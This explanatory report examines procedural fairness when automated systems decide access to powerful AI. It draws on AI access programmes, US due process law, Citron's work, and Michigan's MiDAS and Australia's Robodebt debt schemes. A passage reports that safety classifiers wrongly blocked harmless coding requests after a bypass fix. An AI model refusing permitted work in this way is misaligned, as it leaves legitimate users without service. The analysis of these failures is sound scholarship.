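# Procedural fairness when automated systems decide who may use powerful AI

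## What counts as a fair procedure when access to AI is refused?

Procedural fairness concerns how an institution reaches a decision about a person, including whether the person is told of the decision, learns the grounds, can respond to them and can ask for an impartial review. American courts developed much of the modern law on it in disputes over welfare and disability payments. The same questions now arise over artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models decide who may use them for sensitive work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and they do so largely through software. An access decision is any automated or partly automated decision to allow, downgrade, refuse or withdraw a person's use of an AI capability.

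In 2026 OpenAI refused a security researcher access to Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted security users. The researcher passed the identity check but then got a message that the identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time". According to the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support staff gave no reason, and one said the scheme allowed neither retries nor appeals. Another user described the same message after the same check in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. OpenAI, which now calls the scheme Daybreak, sometimes offers a second attempt, but its support staff still cannot override a refusal or disclose the checks behind it.

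### Four kinds of access decision

The researcher encountered a verification programme, which gives users fewer blocks or stronger models after checking their identity and purpose. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional use case on its *Request Daybreak Access* page. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a similar programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access.

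A request block is a much smaller refusal because it stops only a single request while the person is using the model. The decision is made by a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests, outputs or accounts as allowed or not. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that, by default, the company passes a blocked request to a less capable model, an arrangement called fallback, and tells the user.

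An account ban suspends or terminates a person's or organisation's whole account. The grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated violations of the company's usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal by filling in a form.

Under a government access order, a company must withhold a model from some or all users. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

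### Procedure and outcome

The security researcher may have been ineligible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell. The researcher could only guess at the reason, such as having first applied by mistake for the version meant for organisations. A procedure can be unfair and still reach the right result, as when an official correctly suspects a claimant of lying but never gives the claimant a chance to answer the suspicion. Even under a fair procedure, an honest reviewer can hear both sides and believe the wrong one.

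A fair procedure starts with notice, which tells the affected person what the institution has decided or means to decide, on what grounds, and how to respond. The person then needs enough time and a workable way to respond, before a decision-maker who has no stake in the result. The decision-maker gives reasons, which show whether anyone considered the response. Finally, someone with the power to change the decision reviews it. This review is an appeal when the affected person can request it. These parts depend on one another. For example, someone who does not know the grounds of the refusal has little use for an appeal, because they have nothing definite to rebut.

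The usual argument for a fair procedure is that it reduces errors. People often know things about their own case that the institution does not, such as that two records belong to different people or that a suspicious job has an innocent explanation. Reviewers who must write down their reasons for refusing access are also more likely to notice when they have none.

The other argument is that respect requires an institution that imposes a serious loss on people to explain it and to hear them as people with something to say, even if the hearing changes nothing. The two arguments usually support the same safeguards, but not always. If a classifier never made a mistake, respect would still be a reason to explain its refusals, but accuracy would not.

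### Goldberg and Mathews

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and American courts have used that phrase to decide how much procedure each loss requires. The leading case on public benefits is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on public assistance sued because officials had stopped or were about to stop their payments without first holding a hearing.

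By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the city was offering several procedural protections. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with that person. If a supervisor agreed that payments should stop, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could submit a written statement in support. If the higher official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer, and received back pay if they won. But before payments stopped, the recipient could not appear in person before the official who decided, or question the witnesses.

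The Court held that this omission violated the Constitution. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that welfare is a matter of "statutory entitlement" for people who qualify, so the state could not avoid the issue by calling it a privilege. He then weighed the recipient's loss against the government's interest in acting quickly. The deciding factor was that an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting, and would struggle to fight the bureaucracy while also trying to find food and rent. Saving public money did not outweigh that harm, particularly since the state itself had an interest in not cutting off eligible people. The opinion relied on both justifications for procedure, citing the risk of "honest error or irritable misjudgment" and the nation's commitment to the dignity of everyone within its borders.

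The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but it had to include timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to present evidence and argument orally and to confront adverse witnesses, a lawyer if the recipient could find one, and an impartial decision-maker who had played no part in the decision under review. The decision-maker had to rely on the evidence at the hearing and state the reasons for the decision. The Court accepted the city's notice, which combined a letter with a conversation, but it objected to making people argue in writing. Many recipients could not write effectively, and people cannot adapt a written statement to whatever point turns out to trouble the official.

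A footnote in *Goldberg* matters for any refusal defended on safety grounds. It allows officials to act first and hold the hearing later when delay threatens the public and the private interest is less important. The Court's examples included seizing food unfit for human use and a mislabelled vitamin product. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, with little hope of recovering the money. He also objected that because the ruling rested on a balance of interests, nothing in it indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be".

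Six years later, the Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c*, 1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency was wrong about one of his conditions and already had enough evidence. After his benefits stopped, he sued for the kind of hearing before termination that welfare recipients had won.

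Justice Powell's majority opinion set out three factors that courts still use:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would take.

On the private interest, the Court said that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so a worker who loses them is likely to be less desperate than a welfare recipient. It conceded that the hardship could be significant, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. On the risk of error, it thought written medical reports more reliable than disputed testimony about someone's life, and it gave weight to Eldridge's chance to see the whole file and answer it in writing before the cut-off. On the government's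 interest, it reasoned that nearly everyone would ask for a prior hearing if payments continued until it took place, and that the expense might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that a full hearing after the cut-off, with back pay if he won, was enough.

The law distinguishes between procedure before a loss and procedure after it. *Mathews* treats a limited chance to respond beforehand and a full hearing afterwards as the ordinary arrangement, and *Goldberg* as the exception for people who cannot survive the wait. This works best when winning later can repair the damage. Back pay can repair much of it but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

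The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often officials reversed earlier decisions. The rate was 58.6 per cent for certain appealed decisions but 3.3 per cent overall. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling, because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage and a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. That caution is sound, but it does not address the possibility that the agency's case was just as weak against many people who never appealed.

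### Citron's argument about automation

Both cases assume an official who can explain a decision and be persuaded to change it. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) made the first full argument that automation removes the protections built on that assumption. Before it was published, a commentary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called the article "the opening chapter" of a new field of legal study. Citron wrote about government software that ended medical and food aid, matched travellers against a list of suspected terrorists, and identified parents who supposedly owed child support.

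Notice suffers first, because some systems cut people off with no warning and others generated letters with little explanation. Often no one could have written a better letter, because the software kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step). Citron, citing the administrative-law scholar Jerry Mashaw, writes that people treated this way can no longer plan rationally or make informed choices among their options. This is the respect argument in practical form, and it also applies to people whom the system correctly refused.

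Citron argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over contrary evidence, also undermines hearings. The law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal or financial interest in a case, but it has no comparable rule for one who assumes the computer is right.

Programmers who translate a statute into code have to simplify and interpret it, and a mistake becomes policy for everybody without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. Colorado's benefits system, which went live in September 2004, made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated rules. It also prompted caseworkers to ask whether applicants were beggars, a question found in neither state nor federal policy. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent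 a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5 per cent. That comparison is better evidence than most of Citron's examples, which come from systems already notorious for failing. But it covers only one troubled launch, and Citron accepts that well-built software could remove persistent human errors and treat like cases alike.

Her most original point is about the arithmetic of *Mathews*. Judge Richard Posner had described the test as minimising the sum of two costs, that of wrong decisions and that of running the procedure. Suppose a safeguard costs *C*, lowers the chance of error by *p*, and an error costs the affected person *L*. Looking at one case, a court compares *C* with *p* × *L*. An expert who charges $50,000 to examine a program will never be worth it if the examination lowers the risk of a $2,000 loss by five percentage points, a gain of $100. But if the expert finds a fault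 in the code, the correction carries over to all *N* later cases at almost no extra cost, and the proper comparison is between *C* and *N* × *p* × *L*. Over 10,000 cases the same $50,000 prevents $1 million in expected losses. (The figures are invented; the reasoning is Citron's.)

This works best for software that applies written rules, where someone can find the faulty line and fix it. Classifiers are harder to fix this way. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to stop a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, the change also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. A repair can therefore create new errors, which the calculation has to include.

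The same episode supports another of Citron's warnings, that officials will probably study and fix a screening program if it misses a terrorist, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old. An institution that investigates only the harmful cases it let through (false negatives) will gradually stop more legitimate people (false positives). Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says it uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but a bypass that worries a government still gets far more attention.

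Citron proposed audit trails, training for hearing officers in automation bias, and a requirement that they explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted vendors to release their source code to the public, and agencies to test the software on difficult hypothetical cases before launch. For the terrorist watch list, she accepted that public safety might outweigh the benefits of publishing the code, and discussed an independent board with security clearance that could examine both kinds of error without showing the affected person how the system works.

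### Why compare AI access with benefits?

Benefits systems are a useful comparison because agencies have already used software to make decisions about very large numbers of people, partly to catch the dishonest few. The people they wrongly caught often could not find out why. Auditors and courts later examined what happened, so there is a public record of how the errors arose and which safeguards failed.

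The main difference is that a person who meets the statutory conditions has a legal right to a benefit, while access to a company's model is usually a matter of contract on terms the company wrote. Both Supreme Court decisions start from that right to a benefit. The constitutional guarantee of due process also restrains governments, not private firms, so a refused user of a commercial model generally has a much weaker claim of entitlement than Eldridge had. The question of entitlement arises even when the state decides. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators who may one day license AI developers to specify what entitlement a laboratory has and when it begins.

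That weakens the user's legal claim, but it does not make the refusal more accurate or its grounds easier to guess. The harm from giving access to the wrong person may justify less procedure, or later procedure. An agency that pays the wrong person loses money, whereas a company that gives the wrong person a powerful hacking tool exposes strangers to attack. Some AI refusals are therefore closer to seizing spoiled food, the example in the *Goldberg* footnote, than to stopping welfare payments.

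## How did Michigan's unemployment system accuse innocent people of fraud?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared claimants' records with those of employers, sent a questionnaire when they did not match, ruled on the claimant's guilt and then collected the debt. In 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 70 per cent of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

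Most of the people the review cleared had been overpaid, but they were innocent in the sense that they had not meant to cheat. The fraud finding could turn an overpayment into a debt five times as large.

### How the state came to automate fraud findings

The 2008 recession left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. Around the same time, state auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

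The agency hired two main contractors. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised on fraud policy and managed the project, while FAST Enterprises configured the software. Five accused claimants later sued both firms and several officials. The fullest account of how MiDAS worked comes from a December 2020 opinion in that case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

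CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the finding was too harsh. It suggested offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. But it also wanted the form to tell claimants that the inquiry concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and an examiner to review each decision the software recommended. The agency's new form left out this information, and thousands of cases went through without an examiner's review.

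The agency itself wrote the decision rules, called logic trees, which followed fixed branches from a claimant's answers to a verdict. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 District Court ruling.

### From a mismatch to a debt

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, drew benefits from March to June 2014. The agency came to suspect that she had also earned unreported wages that spring. It later recorded her as earning $733.45 every week from early April to late June, which suggests that it had spread a larger sum evenly across the weeks, a method that Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. On 12 February 2015, MiDAS sent a questionnaire about the wages to her online account. The District Court found that claimants had ten days to answer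 if they had chosen online correspondence and fourteen if they used paper.

Cole did not answer. The logic trees treated silence as proof that a claimant had knowingly lied or concealed something, and on 26 February MiDAS issued a finding of fraud against her. An employee had opened the case, but the later stages were labelled "batch", meaning they were automatic, and the software completed them within seconds.

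MiDAS put the overpayment at $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824, four times as much. State law set the penalty at two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. Wanda Stokes, the state official who oversaw the agency from 2016, told the Associated Press (2017) that these were the highest unemployment fraud penalties in the country and that lawmakers should consider reducing them.

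A claimant then had 30 days to appeal. Without an appeal, MiDAS sent a letter demanding the overpayment, the penalty and interest. If the person still did not pay, it requested any tax refund from the federal and state tax authorities. The agency garnished the person's wages if that did not cover the debt. Cole testified that she never saw the questionnaires or the findings and first learned of the debt around the summer of 2016, from a mailed statement. She filed for bankruptcy that October. The following March she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud, although a settlement made during a bankruptcy is weaker evidence of intent than the outcome of a contested hearing.

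The agency mailed its questionnaires to Kristen Mendyk's former address, and in November 2013 and January 2014 MiDAS made three fraud findings against her, within seconds and outside office hours. By February the agency was charging her $9,355 in overpayments and $22,702 in penalties, plus interest. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. MiDAS had no programming to assess intent, so it could not distinguish a mistake from fraud.

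Claimants who answered the questionnaire could still be found to have committed fraud. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the findings of state auditors who examined the form in April 2016. It asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why they had thought they were entitled to them. Answering "yes" to the first question led to a finding of fraud, and so did answering "no" and ticking any of three particular reasons listed under the second. The auditors doubted that all three reasons proved fraud. One of their examples was a claimant who denied lying and answered that they needed the money.

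Sometimes the underlying record was wrong as well. Government Technology describes a claimant named Kester who had accurately reported quitting his job in August 2013, shortly before MiDAS went live. The agency denied him benefits because of that report, but MiDAS still accused him of fraud. The agency's representative conceded at the hearing that Kester had not committed fraud.

### What the notices left out, and where they went

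The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected the claimant. Unlike the form it replaced, it also did not warn that claimants who failed to respond would be found to have committed fraud. An innocent person could easily mistake it for optional paperwork about a claim that had ended long before.

After a finding, MiDAS sent two letters with the same title and form number but different contents. In the first, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, for example because the claimant had quit a job voluntarily. In the second, it accused the claimant of intentionally misleading it but gave no supporting facts. Neither letter mentioned that claimants with a good reason could appeal after the deadline. Federal standards required enough individual detail for a claimant to understand the decision, according to an article by University of Michigan law students and their clinic's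 director, reprinted by Gerdes. One administrative judge ruled that the agency had denied a claimant due process by failing to identify his false statement, but an appeals commission reversed the ruling, saying the judge had exceeded his authority. The agency later agreed with the auditors that its letters should include facts and reasons.

Many letters went unread because the agency posted them to online accounts that people had used to claim benefits and had no reason to check afterwards. In an earlier ruling, which took the claimants' allegations as true, the District Court noted that MiDAS searched six years of past claims and sometimes failed to send a questionnaire. Some claimants were partly to blame for missing the letters. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's emails and did not read the letters in her account. But she was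 no longer seeking benefits, and she argued that nothing in the emails marked the letters as important.

The April 2016 audit tested 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings the agency made between October 2013 and March 2015. In 46 of the 60, the claimant had not replied to the agency's first request for information. Those 46 findings concerned only 22 people, whom the agency had charged $184,795 in penalties. The sample is small, but it suggests that most fraud findings followed a failure to reply. The auditors also concluded that the agency's attempts to reach these people had met state and federal requirements, so an agency could follow the contact rules of the time and still find people guilty of fraud without their knowing they had been accused.

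People who missed a letter from the agency usually missed their chance to appeal. Teddy Broe did not see the finding that the agency sent to his online account in July 2014, and he did not write to contest it until April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. In November 2015 it reconsidered, decided in his favour and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

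In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, the first claimant in that case, that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency. His right to appeal did not stop the agency from taking his tax refund in June 2015, before it had considered what he submitted. When it finally did, it found that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing. The appeals system was also overloaded, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a February 2016 audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

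### How many findings were wrong?

Journalists and researchers often repeat that MiDAS was wrong 93 per cent of the time. The figure comes from an early stage of the state's review and covers only findings that the software made alone. Associated Press (2017) attributed it to Sander Levin, a congressman who had pressed for the review. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of these software-only findings in 2016. The final results, in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover many more cases and give a somewhat lower error rate.

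| Group of fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, early count | more than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings without an appeal, final count | 62,784 | about 70% |

The counts of people are also easy to confuse. The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. Carr puts the number at about 40,000. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) gives the same figure for the people whose cases it was then reviewing. By the end of the review, the agency counted 49,910 people with cases from the period. Its announcement does not give the number of people cleared. The roughly 44,000 reversals are a count of cases, and one person could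 have several.

The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal but did not announce their outcomes. The director of the University of Michigan clinic, writing in October 2016 with a law student and a lawyer in private practice, said that judges easily dismissed the "vast majority", but gave no count. The February 2016 audit found that judges sided with the agency in 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud. The agency reported that judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of its decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers appeals of every kind.

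The review of unappealed cases is more useful because *Mathews* left open whether an agency's case is just as weak against people who never appeal. In Michigan it often was, and an agency that took the lack of an appeal as a sign that its finding was correct would have been wrong about 70 per cent of the time.

The state agency reversed some fraud findings more for lack of proof than because claimants were proven innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging wages over a quarter, and the state agency reversed findings based on those averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. The state agency was also reviewing its own work under political pressure. Even so, an accusation of intentional fraud should require evidence of intent, and the agency concluded that there was no intent to defraud in most of the cases it reversed.

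### Did it help to have a person involved?

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those the software made alone. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. And even with an investigator involved, 44 per cent were reversed, which is still very high for findings of fraud.

By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent, according to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. Staff had not caught the error because averaging was agency policy. In another 15 per cent, the agency reversed the finding after it reached the claimant and learned something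 new, which the original investigators could also have done.

The contractors argued in court that human examiners had decided most of the five claimants' cases. The District Court was not persuaded, because the examiners applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant steps in Michelle Davison's file. They sent her questionnaire to an old address, and a later notice came back undelivered. She phoned in December 2014 to give a new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire. Two weeks later the agency issued another fraud finding, and it eventually took her tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

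Under CSG's proposal for examiners to review the software's decisions, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. The same problem could arise at an AI company whose staff review a classifier's decisions but see only its label and the rule it applied.

### Turning it off and reopening old cases

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system could not make such findings and that people must first have a chance to rebut the allegations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November, the department formally concluded that the practice had violated the regulations.

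Stopping new fraud findings did not help people who had already been found to have committed fraud. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reported that the state risked losing $100 million in federal funding if it did not reopen cases without an appeal. An agency spokesman responded that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old. The agency still reviewed the cases handled by software alone, and in January 2017 it committed to reviewing those that staff had also handled.

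A federal settlement the following month required the agency to send fraud findings by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks and hold off collection during appeals. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Yet in October an interviewee in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) said the agency was still contesting cases in which people had received no notice and had taken more than a year to discover what had happened.

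### Who received compensation?

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that he had waited too long, and in 2017 an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit started on the day the state first took a person's property. This allowed Bauserman's and Broe's claims to proceed, but not those of a third claimant, Karl Williams. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, the ruling also limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by then. People from whom the state had started collecting earlier could get a refund through the agency's review, but no share of the damages.

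In the second ruling, issued in July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The ordinary process for appealing a benefits decision was not an adequate remedy, because the claimants were challenging the way the agency had taken their property. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and found that it allowed no damages in this case. The court assumed for this ruling that the allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial.

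The state settled for $20 million later that year. In late January 2024, eight years after Bauserman sued, Michigan's Court of Claims approved the settlement for a class of about 3,000 people, according to Carr. That averages roughly $6,700 each before any deductions.

The federal case went worse for the claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let it proceed on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. But the trial judge declined to let the claimants represent a wider class, and the evidence showed that the four who remained had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The state had taken their money months or years after sending the notices. In 2021 the trial judge found that the agency's forms were too vague to tell people they were accused of fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*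 (2023), the same appeals court held that *Goldberg*, which concerned people who were still receiving welfare, did not clearly cover people whose benefits had already ended. It therefore granted the last two supervisors immunity and did not decide whether the forms violated the constitution.

The contractors did not have that immunity. FAST argued that it had only built what the agency ordered. The District Court held that following orders did not break the link between FAST's work and the claimants' losses, and in 2021 it allowed the claims against both firms to continue. The four claimants then settled with the firms for $180,000, and each firm maintained that it would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. No court made a final ruling on how far a company is liable when it builds an unfair system to a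 client's specifications.

MiDAS was still in use after most of the litigation had ended, but it no longer made automatic fraud findings. In December 2023, the agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated" technology (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). The state had hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement and planned to have it running by 2025.

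## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme raise false debts?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people without proper evidence that it had overpaid them. The scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year, much as Michigan's agency had averaged wages over a quarter. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the government claimed a debt unless the person could disprove it. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful claims at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.)

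### From an annual total to a fortnightly debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more exact pay records.

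A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later investigated how Robodebt replaced this work. According to the overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on involving as few staff as possible. But the earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money, so the remaining files were less promising.

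The tax office data showed the total an employer had paid a person and the period of employment. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and calculated how much the person's benefit should have been reduced in each one. Employers did not have to give exact dates within the financial year, and many listed the whole year for someone who had worked only part of it.

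Suppose, for example, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The employer reports $26,000 for the full year.

| | Fortnights 1–13: working, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit, no work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
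| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | none to reduce | $0 |
| Reduction based on the average | none to reduce | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |

The false debt is 13 × $425 = $5,525, and a 10 per cent penalty like Robodebt's would add $552.50. This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. If the employer had listed the exact dates, the software would have placed all the earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt.

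Averaging can also miss real debts. Under the same invented rule, someone on benefit all year who secretly earns $300 every other fortnight should lose $75 of benefit each time, or $975 over the year. The average is $150 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains on the blog Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed people earned a steady income throughout the year, which many benefit recipients do not. Averaging worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

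### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Averages would not have met this legal test even if they had usually been close to actual earnings.

Terry Carney, a law professor who decided some of the early Robodebt appeals, identifies three legal errors in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026): the scheme used average income in place of actual income, reversed the burden of proof, and lacked any evidence capable of proving a debt. Officials could charge the penalty only if the recipient had failed to report a change in income, and average income is not evidence of such a failure. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for charging the penalty.

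Some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts did owe money. They had been overpaid, and when officials recalculated their debts from proper records, the new figure was at least as high as the amount already collected.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

The first letter told people to go online to confirm or correct the employer's figures. Those who did not respond got a debt calculated from the average. Many who logged in and confirmed an accurate annual total also got one, because nothing warned them that the software would average it. To avoid this, they had to provide details of their pay from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had said they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number to force people to use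 the website.

Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, as in Michigan. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The department went ahead anyway and sent 20,000 notifications a week from September 2016. By late January 2017, according to the Commission's overview, 76 per cent of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

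Shifting the burden of proof also made the faulty method harder to notice. The department had nothing on file to contradict its income average unless the person found their payslips. If they did, staff could recalculate the debt, and the correction looked like the result of new information. Either way, officials could avoid asking whether they had ever had enough evidence to claim a debt.

The law required the government to prove that a person owed a debt. Slides by Carney (2020) cite *McDonald*, a 1984 Federal Court case that in practice left this burden with Centrelink, and an older High Court principle that made the burden heavier. In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), Carney wrote that the government had never publicly explained why it thought it could reverse the burden.

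Robodebt made people prove that they did not owe the government money. Banning a user's account for suspected misuse of a powerful AI model is closer to that situation than a verification programme is, especially if the company does not tell the user what it suspects. A verification programme can reasonably ask applicants for evidence of their work, because people who apply for something usually have to show that they qualify.

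### Why successful appeals did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they had the confidence and could work out from the department's documents what had happened. Carney, then a member of the tribunal, first ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted the method, a rejection rate of 79 per cent. The Commission also found that those 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services, gave parliament a slightly lower count of 424 rejections (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

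The department usually did what the tribunal ordered in the individual case, such as obtaining better evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. If it thought the rulings were wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions were public. First-tier hearings were private, and first-tier decisions were unpublished. The Commission found that by not appealing, officials avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had learned the content and number of the rulings.

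Legislation required the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The department had also agreed with the Department of Human Services that Human Services would refer decisions involving significant errors of law. Human Services disagreed with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt but did not refer them.

Some officials may not have known about the rulings. A manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the key 2017 decision, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is a fair reason for one manager to miss one ruling, but it does not explain why the department had no reliable way to spot repeated rulings against the same method.

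Citron argued for spending more on safeguards because finding a fault in one case could lead to fixing it in thousands. In Australia, the tribunal found the same fault hundreds of times, but the department corrected only those cases. An AI company could repeat this mistake by restoring a wrongly banned account without checking whether the same rule had wrongly banned other people.

### Legal advice and the Ombudsman

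In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed to develop the plan along with the legal changes it needed. Yet by early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed.

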